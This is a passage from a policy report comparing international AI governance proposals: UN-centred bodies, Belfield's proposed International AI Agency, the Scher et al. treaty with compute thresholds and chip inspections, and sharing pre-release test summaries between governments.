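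Supporters of the UN route want it to do more. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written largely by Chinese contributors, argues for a system centred on the UN. It also lists China's proposal for a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) was optimistic that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists.

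But UN members would need to agree on a body with real powers, and the two leading AI countries are moving apart, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) concluded from the year's meetings. As with the Baruch Plan, a proposal that seems to protect one power's lead is unlikely to persuade its rival. China could see a US-designed inspection system that way, and the US could see a UN-centred system designed by China as an attempt to slow American companies down.

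The scientific panel might be more useful to governments without testers if institutes gave it short summaries of their findings. It could then tell every member which dangerous abilities had appeared and how widespread they were. This would depend on institutes contributing voluntarily, and the panel would probably publish too late to affect any particular release.

### Proposals for an international testing body

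In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes growing an International AI Agency out of the existing institutes. The institutes would first test frontier models and build their network. Governments would then agree on safeguards at AI summits, and the new agency would monitor whether countries complied. In the last phase, the agency would try out inspections of the data centres where developers train their models.

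Belfield applies the optimists' momentum argument to AI, expecting the early steps to create pressure for the later ones by giving governments reasons to harmonise their standards and close loopholes. The record since 2024 supports only the first part of this argument, because institutes have tested models and run joint exercises but haven't agreed on safeguards for an agency to monitor.

The proposal would give countries a strong reason to join, because only those whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips. This would deliberately reproduce the domino effect. It would also give the United States much of the power over admission, because the scheme builds on existing chip export controls. Belfield acknowledges that the approach becomes less convincing if developers learn to make much better models without much more computing power.

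*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a very different plan, which starts with the general agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop development of AI far more capable than people. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those that use more than 10²². Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them.

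This plan doesn't depend on testing agreements, and it avoids one of their weaknesses because inspectors wouldn't have to discover what a finished model can do. But it would require far more of governments, and the plan acknowledges that the political will doesn't yet exist. If that will appeared suddenly, for example after a serious accident, a detailed plan could matter a great deal, much as the IAEA's experience did in 1968.

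| Route | Who may join | Access to models before release |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six American companies so far | None for governments |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they all agree | Undecided |
| Britain's offer of expertise | Other countries, with no published conditions | None of its own |
| UN panel and dialogue | All UN members, through the dialogue | None |
| Belfield's agency | At first, countries with testing institutes | Yes, through those institutes |
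| Scher and colleagues' treaty | All countries, led by the United States and China | Checks on chips and training instead |

The nuclear transfer of 1963 suggests a smaller step than any of these. It involved only two countries and the IAEA, and it changed who carried out an existing inspection without creating a new one. Similarly, a developer and UK AISI could agree to give a third government a summary of each test before release. If several governments signed the same text, the International Network could take over distributing the summaries. The United States could still object, but it would be conceding much less than if it admitted foreign inspectors.
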